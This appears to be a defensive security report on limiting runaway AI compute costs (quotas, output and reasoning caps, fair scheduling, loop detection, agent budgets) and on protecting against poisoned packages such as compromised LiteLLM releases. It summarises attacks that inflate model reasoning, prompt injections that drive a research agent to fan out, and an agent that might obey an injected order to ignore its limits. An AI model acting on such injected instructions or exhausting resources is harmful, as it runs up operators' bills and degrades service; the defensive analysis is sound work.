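Falling back to another model can help an attacker. If a prompt makes one model reason until the request times out, the gateway may send the same prompt to the next model, leaving the operator to pay for both attempts. OverThink's decoys worked on models they were not designed for, so switching models would not reliably stop them.

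### Duties to report

Three EU laws can oblige an organisation to report such an incident.

| Law | Who has to report | What they report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2025 |
| NIS2, a cybersecurity directive | Organisations in important sectors, including cloud and data-centre companies | Significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | 18 October 2024, through national laws that several countries passed late |
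| DORA, a regulation for the financial sector | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major computer incidents, within 4 hours of classifying them as major and 24 hours of learning of them | 17 January 2025 |

The AI Act has a similar duty for high-risk AI systems, on a later timetable. An ordinary chatbot outage would rarely meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. DORA is more likely to apply, because a bank has to report a major incident even when the fault lies in a supplier's software.

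NIS2 also counts severe financial loss, so an attack that only raises the bill could qualify. For cloud companies and some other digital providers, the threshold is €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Mandiant's $50,000 accounting loop would meet that threshold only at small companies.

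## Which defences limit runaway consumption, and what do they cost?

An operator can limit a resource-heavy request when it arrives, while it waits to be processed, while the model generates its response and, if an agent sent it, before the agent's next step. No single control stops every attack, and most controls also inconvenience some honest users.

### Accounts and quotas

Requiring an account or a key lets the operator tell users apart and keeps out anonymous ones. It does not stop someone with a stolen key, or indirect prompt injection, where the resource-heavy request comes from a legitimate user's agent.

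Once users have accounts, the operator can give each a quota. OWASP recommends limiting the number of requests one source can send in a given period. Because requests differ so much in cost, a quota protects the budget better if it counts tokens or money.

A token quota is harder to enforce than a request quota because an answer's length is unknown until it ends. The server can either reserve the maximum length when the request arrives or count the tokens afterwards. Suppose a user is allowed 100,000 output tokens a minute and each answer can be up to 4,000 tokens long. If the server reserves the maximum, the user can start only 25 requests a minute, although 25 ordinary answers of 300 tokens would use just 7,500. If it counts afterwards, the user can send 200 requests at once and use up to 800,000 tokens before the server has a total to check. Allowing each user at most ten open requests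 would limit the overshoot to 40,000 tokens.

A quota set in money also accounts for the different prices of input, output, cached text and web searches. On Opus 5.5, $10 a day pays for about 1,560 ordinary answers of 300 tokens or 15 answers of 32,000 tokens. The operator's own software has to add up the spending as it happens, because a cloud provider's billing data can arrive a day late.

Forcepoint, the security company that simulated an attack on a research agent, recommends separate budgets for keys, users and teams, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* Per-user budgets matter because a company with a public chatbot often calls its model provider with one key for all visitors. If only that key has a budget, one visitor can use up the budget for everyone.

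### Caps on input, output and reasoning

A cap on input length stops very long prompts, such as the 20,000-token ones that overload one GPU out of several, but it also blocks users with long documents. It does nothing against ReasoningBomb, whose shortest prompts averaged 60 tokens.

A cap on output limits how long a request can keep its slot. Take the 64-slot server again, with ordinary users filling 50 slots, and assume that it now writes 50 tokens a second for each request. An attacker sends ten requests a minute, each drawing an 18,000-token answer that lasts six minutes. Since the slots in use equal the arrival rate times the holding time, the attacker needs 60 slots. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, each attack request lasts at most 80 seconds, and the attacker needs only

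10/60 × 80 ≈ 13 slots

Together with the ordinary users, that fills 63 of the 64 slots. The cap has cut the attacker's share by more than three-quarters, but the server is almost full. Because requests arrive unevenly, users would often have to wait, and one more attack request a minute would push average demand above 64 slots. At 30 tokens a second, the speed in the earlier example, the capped answers would need 22 slots and the server would already be overloaded.

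The cap therefore also needs a per-user limit. If each user can have at most two requests open, this attacker holds two slots and would need seven accounts to fill the 14 free ones.

How many honest users a token cap affects depends on what they use the model for. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Loop* that over 99.7% of the responses in ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were shorter than 2,000 tokens. A 4,000-token cap would rarely affect such conversations. But in the ReasoningBomb tests, responses to ordinary competition mathematics problems averaged nearly 12,000 tokens, so the same cap would cut off many legitimate answers. If a reasoning model reaches the cap before it starts its answer, the operator still pays for the reasoning but the user gets no answer.

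A tight cap also gives only limited protection. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, ordinary users still lost more than a quarter of their throughput under a 4,000-token cap, so the operator would have many unfinished answers as well as a slower service.

A thinking budget limits reasoning separately from the answer, leaving room for the answer. Researchers do not seem to have measured how well it works against attacks, though they have studied how to shorten reasoning in normal use. CoT-Valve, described in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, adjusts a model's parameters to make its reasoning shorter or longer. It cut QwQ-32B's reasoning on the easy GSM8K problems from 741 tokens to 225 with almost no loss of accuracy. On the much harder AIME problems, it cut reasoning only from 6,827 tokens to 4,629, with one additional error.

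Those savings are averages for honest questions, and an attacker looks for the exceptions. Another method in the survey, CGRS, suppresses words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" when the entropy of the model's predictions is low enough to suggest confidence. Chatter Attack induces such words but also raises the entropy, so CGRS might never step in. Nobody appears to have tested the two together. The survey concludes that most work on overlong reasoning aims to save money in normal use and that few methods deal with attackers.

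### Sharing the server fairly

A limit on open requests applies even when the server is idle. *Fair scheduling* instead restricts a heavy user only when other people are waiting. One such method is the *Virtual Token Counter*, from *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024). It keeps a running total for each user and follows three rules:

1. Whenever the model writes a token for a user, the server adds it to that user's total.
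2. When there is room for another request, the server takes one from the waiting user with the lowest total.
3. When a user who had nothing waiting sends a new request, the server raises that user's total to at least the lowest total among the users already in the queue.

The third rule stops people from building up priority while they are idle. Suppose everyone in the queue has a total of about 50,000 tokens and someone returns from a day's absence with 1,000. Without the rule, that person would go first until they had used another 49,000 tokens, and an attacker could leave an account idle to get this advantage.

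The method does not need to predict how long an answer will be, because the total rises as the model writes. An operator can also measure service differently, for example by giving output tokens more weight than input tokens.

On the 64-slot server, the attacker's total would soon be far above everyone else's, so ordinary users would go ahead whenever they were waiting. The attacker could no longer take two-thirds of the slots, as it could under first come, first served. However, the scheduler doesn't interrupt running requests, so if the attacker gets a slot in a quiet moment, an 18,000-token answer keeps it for six minutes, even if a queue forms seconds later. With the 4,000-token cap, the slot is free again after 80 seconds, so the cap and the scheduler work better together than either does alone.

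The scheduler divides capacity among accounts, regardless of who owns them. If 100 ordinary users share a full server with an attacker who has 100 accounts, the attacker can take up to half of the capacity.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work. One 32,000-token answer requires about 64 times as many KV cache reads as 107 answers of 300 tokens, although the total output is nearly the same. *Equinox* (2025) accepts that the Virtual Token Counter improves on first come, first served scheduling and requests-per-minute limits, but argues that no single measure can be fair to everyone. It keeps separate counters for the service each user receives and the resources they consume, and relies on predictions to balance them. Attack prompts may be the hardest to predict because they are designed to turn a short request into a long answer.

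The larger server in the ThinkTrap tests is at least one measured case in which scheduling alone kept a server running.

### Detecting attacks while the model writes

The operator could also try to recognise attacks and stop only those. As the model writes, the loop detector by Yu and colleagues records which internal units are active for each token and compares the pattern with those of the other tokens in the text. The closest match is about 85% identical in normal text and above 95% in a loop, even when the model changes a name or a number in each repetition. A small neural network uses these similarities to detect loops and end the answer. Each check takes 0.36 milliseconds, compared with the 14 to 25 milliseconds GPT-4o takes to write one token.

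Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, judge users by how their requests behave. After each request, the system compares its running time, use of the GPU and length with those of ordinary requests. Normal requests raise the user's reputation score and abnormal ones lower it. The server gives priority to users with high scores, and the score also sets the length at which it starts pushing an answer to end:

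limit = L_min + (score / starting score) × (L_max − L_min)

L_max is the longest answer the system allows, and L_min is twice the average length. With L_min at 600 and L_max at 16,000, a user whose score has fallen by half would have a limit of 8,300 tokens. Beyond that limit, the system makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, especially if the text repeats itself, but does not cut the answer off.

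The table compares these two defences with the combined checks from the ReasoningBomb tests.

| Defence | Attack | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' loop detector | Random-looking prompts that cause loops | 83% | 2.6% of honest requests |
| PD3F | Crabs | 98% | 1% of flagged requests |
| PD3F | Two attacks that cause repetitive output | Nearly 100% | 1% of flagged requests |
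| Improbable-text filter and GPT-4o | Engorgio and Crabs | 100% | 1.1% of AIME questions |
| Improbable-text filter and GPT-4o | ReasoningBomb | 1.6% | 1.1% of AIME questions |

The detection rate collapses for ReasoningBomb, whose puzzles look like honest questions. The filter on prompts caught only 0.2% of them by itself.

The loop detector caught 83% of loops on average, ranging from all of them on Vicuna-7B to half on Llama-2-13B. Its reported accuracy on Llama-2-13B was still 95%, because only about a tenth of the test requests for that model caused loops and the detector raised no false alarms.

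False alarms matter more in real traffic, where attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, the detector would catch about 83 of them. It examines only answers that reach 400 tokens, which about 22% of ordinary answers do. If it wrongly stops 2.6% of those, it cuts off about 570 ordinary answers. An operator could reduce the harm by slowing suspicious requests instead of ending them.

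The loop detector also needs access to the model's internal activity, so only someone who runs the model can use it. Customers of a commercial model would have to rely on the provider.

PD3F looks stronger. In most tests under attack, it served honest users at more than four times the rate of first-come, first-served scheduling. But the honest requests came from standard test sets, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which mostly need short answers and are easy to tell from attacks. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also built PD3F, warn in a later survey that the thresholds may flag long but legitimate jobs such as writing code, and they expect "substantial false positives in real deployments".

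PD3F can also slow a system down when nobody is attacking it. Zhang and colleagues write that it performs about as well as ordinary scheduling in normal use. That holds for five of the six models, which took between 20% less and 5% more time than under first-come, first-served scheduling. The sixth, Llama-70B, took 67% longer to finish the same requests.

PD3F uses a request's total running time and length, so it can assess the request only after it has finished. Its formula also gives a new account the full maximum length, so an attacker who keeps opening accounts would get at least one long answer from each. The team ran all its tests on its own servers with simulated users, so it is unclear how much this would matter in a public service.

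A safety filter that is itself a model can also be overloaded, so operators must decide beforehand whether requests go through unchecked or fail when the filter does not respond.

### Limits on an agent's steps and spending

An agent needs limits on its whole run, since each step may look ordinary. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, for each task and for each day. The software that enforces these budgets should check them before every call rather than report overruns afterwards. It should also run outside the agent's loop, because an agent that enforces its own limits might follow an injected instruction to ignore them. Amazon sells products that do this, but the reasoning applies whichever product an operator uses.

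A separate cap on tool calls is useful because a call can cost money twice, once for the outside service and again when the model reads the result. AWS also recommends limiting how fast the context grows. In the earlier example of a 200-turn run, the agent processes 21.9 million input tokens. Capping the context at 50,000 tokens would cut that to about 9.2 million.

Capping an agent's context can backfire with prompt caching, because trimming the oldest messages at every turn loses most of the discount. If only the first 10,000 tokens stayed cached, the capped run would cost about $26 in input, compared with $5.17 for the uncapped run with full caching. Summarising the history occasionally, in large steps, avoids most of the extra cost, but the agent may lose details it needs later.

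A depth limit stops an agent from following leads indefinitely. If every source lists five further topics and the agent looks up all of them, two levels take 30 lookups and four take 780 (5 + 25 + 125 + 625).

Forcepoint also ran its poisoned-source simulation with limits of this kind. The table shows the results as SC Media reports them.

| Research agent | Tool calls | Simulated cost |
|---|---|---|
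| No limit on depth or budget | 500 | $10 |
| Call budget, depth limit and circuit breaker | 1 | $0.02 |

The *circuit breaker* stopped the run when it detected that one task was branching into too many others. The 500-fold difference is weak evidence of the size of the benefit, because Forcepoint chose both the 500-call ceiling and the price per call for the demonstration. The agent also called a simulated tool instead of a live website, and the flat price per call left out the growing cost of re-reading the conversation.

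The simulation shows that such limits can stop a fan-out almost at once, but not how they affect legitimate work. A research agent is supposed to follow related topics, so a breaker that trips after one call might also stop it from investigating a broad subject. SC Media's account gives no false-alarm rate, which an operator would need to choose the threshold.

Mandiant's accounting agent is a clearer case for a limit on calls. At its average price per call, a limit of 500 calls would have stopped it at roughly $1,700 instead of $50,000, and few ledger corrections would need that many attempts. The limit would also have reduced the damage to live transactions, but it could not have undone changes the agent had already made.

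The malicious tool server in *Beyond Max Tokens* needs only about six calls, so a ceiling on the cost of each run works better against it than a limit on the number of calls. A $0.50 ceiling would block about three-quarters of the $2 that the attack costs per question, but Anthropic's example of an ordinary one-hour coding session costs $0.58. Ceilings therefore have to differ by task, and someone has to keep adjusting them. Even with a $0.50 ceiling, 10,000 attacked questions could cost $5,000, which is why Forcepoint also recommends tracking spending by user, key and tool.

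### When the money runs out

A hard spending cap limits the bill, but it also lets an attacker cause an outage without overloading any servers. Suppose a company runs a public chatbot on Opus 5.5 and caps its spending at $500 a day. An attacker who sends 60 requests a minute, each producing a 32,000-token answer, would reach the cap in 13 minutes. The chatbot would then be down until the next day, when the attacker could do the same again. Without a cap, the same traffic would cost about $55,000 a day.

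An alert without a cap keeps the service running but doesn't stop runaway consumption. If nobody responds to a night-time alert for two hours, the bill at this rate reaches $4,600. The catalogue of controls from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists alerts for unusual spending separately from rate limits, and an operator needs both.

Per-user budgets make it harder for an attacker to exhaust the overall budget. If each user of the chatbot can spend at most $5 a day, the attacker needs 100 accounts to use up the $500 daily budget. This works only if the company can tell its users apart. A visitor to a public website who isn't logged in can often appear as a new user, and requiring a login drives some honest visitors away.

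The operator can also slow the service down before the budget runs out. AWS suggests lowering the allowed request rate as spending approaches the daily limit, and stopping only the runs that have gone out of control. OWASP recommends keeping part of the service working under heavy load. A chatbot could, for example, switch to a cheaper model or give shorter answers. Users get worse answers for a while, but the attacker has to send more requests to do the same damage.

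Whether an outage or a large bill is worse depends on the service. A shop can probably accept a hard cap that takes its product chatbot offline for an afternoon. A hospital or bank that relies on an AI system during working hours could lose far more from an outage than from the bill, so it has reason to set the cap high, pay someone to watch the alerts and keep a separate budget for its essential applications.

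## Which defences stop poisoned dependencies?

People who install packages can defend against poisoned ones by accepting only the exact files they have specified, or by waiting before they install a new release. Publishers can limit which people and programs are allowed to issue a release. Output caps and spending limits don't stop a poisoned package, because the malicious code runs on the operator's own machines and may never send the model a request.

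The table shows whether these controls would have stopped the documented attacks. "Yes" means that the control, if used properly beforehand, would have prevented the malicious release or kept it off a user's machine.

| Control | torchtriton, 2022 | Ultralytics, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | TanStack, May 2026 | mistralai, May 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Malicious models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
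| Pinning with hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three-day wait | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | No | Second round | Probably | No | Probably | No | No |
| Approval by a second person | No | No | No | Unlikely | No | No | No |
| Checking provenance records | No | Second round | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Immutable tags | No | No | Only for other Trivy users | No | No | No | No |
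| Isolated builds and secrets | No | First round | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model format without code | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The table leaves out the malicious OpenClaw skills. Their instructions asked users to install malware from elsewhere, which none of these controls covers.

### Pinning

A *lock file* lists every dependency, including transitive ones, with its exact version and the hashes of the files the installer may accept. In all six package attacks the malicious file was new, so it could not have matched a hash recorded earlier.

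Pinning a version number without a hash is a weaker check. A PyPI release can contain several files for different systems, and installers generally prefer a file built for the user's exact system over a generic one. Until July 2026, somebody with a stolen publishing token could add such a file to a years-old release, and a user who had pinned that version would have received it. PyPI's incident report on the March attack warns that pip's "freeze" command, which many developers use to pin dependencies, records versions but not hashes.

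The same report estimates how many users do not pin versions. Users downloaded the two malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in March. LiteLLM usually gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and from that rate PyPI calculates that 40% to 50% of installs fetched the newest version. In October, downloads of the malicious version came to only about a fifth of normal traffic. More users may have started pinning or waiting after March, but the two figures are hard to compare because they come from different sources and traffic varies over the day.

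Pinning protects a user only until the next update. If a developer refreshes the lock file while a malicious release is available, every later install will fetch the malicious file. Pinning also has to cover the tools that build the software, such as the Trivy scanner that LiteLLM's pipeline installed without specifying a version.

### Waiting a few days

A *cooldown* makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age. The Python installer uv already had such a setting in March, and PyPI's report said pip would accept a relative period like "three days" from version 26.1. GitHub's Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing a new release as a dependency update. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* quotes GitHub's reasoning that this takes users "past the window where most of these attacks live".

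The record supports waiting three days before installing a new release. The bad LiteLLM release in October lasted under two hours on PyPI, and no bad version of Ultralytics lasted much more than 12 hours. For the March LiteLLM attack, PyPI's report puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM puts it at 40 minutes, but PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure deserves more weight. Users could install torchtriton for five days, so a three-day wait would have protected them for only part of that time.

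Cooldowns work as long as security companies keep examining new packages and can detect the malware in them. If everybody waits, no user will discover it by installing the package, as happened in March, when a user's computer crashed and PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload. In October, security companies spotted the release within six minutes, without needing a victim to report it. They would find it harder to recognise a package that held only a downloader, like the October release's second component, with nothing to fetch for the first week.

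Removal can also lag behind detection. PyPI now quarantines a package automatically when enough trusted reporters flag it. It quarantined Telnyx this way, a second package that the attackers compromised in March, but nearly two hours after the first report.

A cooldown counts from the date of a release, so it does not help when someone moves an existing version label to different code. Attackers did this in March with the version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on and, according to Trend Micro, with all seven labels of a related add-on. Immutable tags, which are labels that nobody can move after publication, would have protected the pipelines that used those labels. So would identifying the code by its hash, which changes whenever the code does.

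### Publishing credentials and isolated builds

Trusted Publishing replaces a stored registry password with a short-lived credential that the release pipeline requests for each release. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide that Mozilla.ai published after the March attack, says that this "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That is nearly right for stolen upload tokens, which attackers used to get into PyPI in March and in the second round at Ultralytics. The same is probably true of mistralai, since that project has no record of a release run for the malicious version.

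It is not true of poisoned releases in general, because the TanStack and October LiteLLM attacks went through pipelines that already used such credentials.

Trusted Publishing needs isolation to work well. If LiteLLM had switched to short-lived credentials before March but left its scanner in the same environment, the malicious scanner might have been able to request one. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four separate environments, and LiteLLM also moved publishing to a separate repository. This separation would have stopped the March attack. At TanStack and Ultralytics, strangers' proposals could write to the same cache that releases read from, and separate caches would have stopped the tampered builds.

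### What a signature proves

To sign a file, the publisher computes its hash and encodes the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the signer held the secret key. The check does not cover what the file does or what source code it came from.

LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after March. According to Dholakia and Jaff, this was meant to protect users even if somebody stole the publishing credentials, tampered with files in a registry or moved a tag. A signature helps in all three cases because the attacker lacks the signing key. The October attacker did not need the key, because LiteLLM's own pipeline fetched the source from the lookalike repository, built it and signed the result.

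Since 15 November 2026 LiteLLM has signed its images without a stored key. According to LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide*, each release now goes through these steps:

1. The release run asks Sigstore, a public signing service, for a certificate.
2. Sigstore issues one that is valid only briefly and names the exact workflow and branch that asked for it.
3. The run signs the image, and the signature goes into a public log.
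4. A user who checks the image confirms the signature, its entry in the log and the workflow's name.

This removes the danger that someone copies the key. LiteLLM had to replace its stored key after the October attack, and it tells users to trust the old key's signatures only on images published before version 1.107.0. Anyone who had copied the old key could have used it months later to sign a malicious image on their own computer.

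Keyless signing would probably not have stopped the October attack. Users now check the name of the repository's release workflow, which the attacker altered. The altered workflow would still have had the right name and received a valid certificate. The guide says that verification "identifies who signed the image" and recommends testing a verified image before deploying it.

A *provenance record* can include the source repository as well as a signature. Help Net Security reported that the October image's build records named the lookalike repository, so an automatic check could have compared that name with the expected one and refused the image. This only works if the build service fills in the name itself, because an attacker who controls the workflow could write the correct name into any field the workflow supplies.

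Users who required a signed record would have rejected the second round of malicious Ultralytics versions, which had none, but accepted the first. LiteLLM users had no such records to check during the March attack, because LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing, which produces them on PyPI, only afterwards.

### Why LiteLLM's hardening failed

On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls", but the company's later investigation suggests that they were not independent. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces them all to one token, which belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation.

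The approval rules worked at first. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release repository build from the lookalike, but nobody approved it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push the change directly. GitHub normally asks for a second login factor before sensitive actions, but not for tokens of this type, because the user already passed that check when creating the token.

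LiteLLM had relaxed its office-laptop rule for releases that week, but Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have relaxed it anyway with the owner's token. They think the attacker used two engineers' tokens instead because changing the rules would have left more traces. The relaxation therefore made the attack easier to carry out and harder to notice, but restoring the old rule would not by itself prevent another attack.

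Requiring a second person's approval protects a project only if the accounts that can cancel the requirement are secure. LiteLLM's agent platform needed the owner's token only to propose code changes, and a token limited to that task would have given the attacker far less access. Approval also does not stop attackers who upload straight to the registry, as the attackers did in March. At TanStack, a second reviewer would have seen only the maintainer's legitimate change.

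LiteLLM's first response was drastic. It removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was sure of, and set out to revoke every token for every internal system and supplier, whether or not the attacker had seen it. That addresses the mistake behind the attack, the unrevoked master key. The longer-term changes came over the following weeks:

- 23 October: a new signing key.
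- 2 November: changes to the release schedule and a trial of a long-term-support version.
- 12 November: a *Private Registry*, through which organisations receive fixes for the most severe flaws before LiteLLM publishes them.
- 15 November: keyless signing.
- 23 November: an announcement that Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, had helped harden the software, with fixes still to come.

No known attack has yet tested these changes, and the March reforms also looked thorough until the October attack. Two of the changes, the new key and keyless signing, guard against a method that the October attacker did not use.

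### What the registries changed

In July, PyPI closed the loophole in version pinning by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, even when the uploader has a valid token (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). PyPI knows of no attacker who had used the loophole, and thinks attackers had not noticed it. The rule would not have stopped any attack in the table, because every attacker published a new version or package.

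Developers first discussed closing old releases to new files in January 2024, but the idea stalled because some projects add files to old releases when a new version of Python comes out. They revived it after the LiteLLM and Telnyx compromises. PyPI then found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. A wider count in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion on the Python developers' forum, found 1,295 projects that had added any file that late to a release from 2025 onwards, or two to three projects a day. These projects now have to publish a new version instead. The rule also applied to PyPI's test site, and maintainers in the same discussion complained that this broke the workflows they use to rehearse releases.

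The rule leaves recent releases open to new files. LiteLLM publishes a new version roughly every week, so at any time its latest one or two releases can still accept files. PyPI also asks users not to rely on the rule yet, because installers cannot confirm that a release is closed. A planned upload system should let them do so.

In response to the first Shai-Hulud worm in 2025, GitHub, which owns the npm registry, retired npm's old long-lived publishing tokens, shortened the life of the remaining ones and encouraged projects to use Trusted Publishing. These changes make stolen tokens expire sooner, but they did not stop the Mini Shai-Hulud worm at TanStack, because it spread within minutes of obtaining its credentials.

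Hugging Face has mostly relied on scanning uploaded models and on promoting a safer file format.

### Controls on model files

The *safetensors* format stores a model's weights as raw numbers, after a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each block. Loading a safetensors file just copies those numbers into memory, because the file, unlike a pickle file, contains no instructions to run. An operator who accepted only safetensors would have rejected the malicious models that ReversingLabs found in 2025, whether or not a scanner recognised them.

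The safetensors format protects only the loading step. It does not cover the separate Python scripts that come with some models, or how the model behaves once loaded, so a safetensors file can hold the weights of a model with a backdoor that lengthens its answers.

Model signing works much like image signing. The publisher computes a hash of each file in the model, lists the hashes in a single document and signs it. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for this, which can also use Sigstore. Checking the signature would reveal whether somebody had altered a model after its publisher released it. Signing would not have stopped the 2025 models, because their uploader could have signed them. It also cannot detect weights that the publisher poisoned before signing, or that somebody later altered in memory, as with BitHydra.

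### What the controls cost

Pinning a dependency to an old version also keeps that version's flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM 1.82.6 was the natural version to go back to. But LiteLLM later disclosed that every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which let attackers inject database commands. An operator who stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the March malware but was still exposed to this flaw.

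Pinning is harder to maintain when a project releases often. LiteLLM said in June that it would concentrate on supporting its four most recent stable lines, which is about a month of releases at one new line a week. An operator who pins for longer may have to make a large upgrade to get a fix. A long-term-support version, which usually receives fixes without new features, would reduce this problem if LiteLLM's trial of one becomes permanent.

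Waiting also delays security fixes, so Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. LiteLLM argues that even prompt public fixes have become risky, because attackers can use AI agents to work out the flaw from the patch before users upgrade. It gives this as its reason for the Private Registry. Users outside the registry will get the most severe fixes later than those inside it, at the same time as attackers.

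Caution can also become a habit. In the billing failure at FutureSearch, the company passed over a fix that had been available for three weeks.

These defences also take work. Somebody has to review each update to a lock file, and the Mozilla.ai guide says that pinning packages by hand does not scale to hundreds of dependencies. Keyless signing made some checks harder. Google's built-in tool for verifying images cannot read the new signatures and Amazon has no native check, so customers of either have to add a verification step to their own deployment pipeline.

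Publishers must do much of the work of these defences, and many have few people to do it. A project with one maintainer cannot have a second person approve its releases. LiteLLM, a company with large corporate customers, was still advertising for a security engineer and a pipeline engineer in the week after the March attack. It relaxed its approval rule in October because customers wanted bug fixes every day. The malicious release went out at 4:40 a.m. Pacific time, and LiteLLM did not learn of it for more than an hour. The Docker images stayed up longest because the company first had to wake the people who could remove them.
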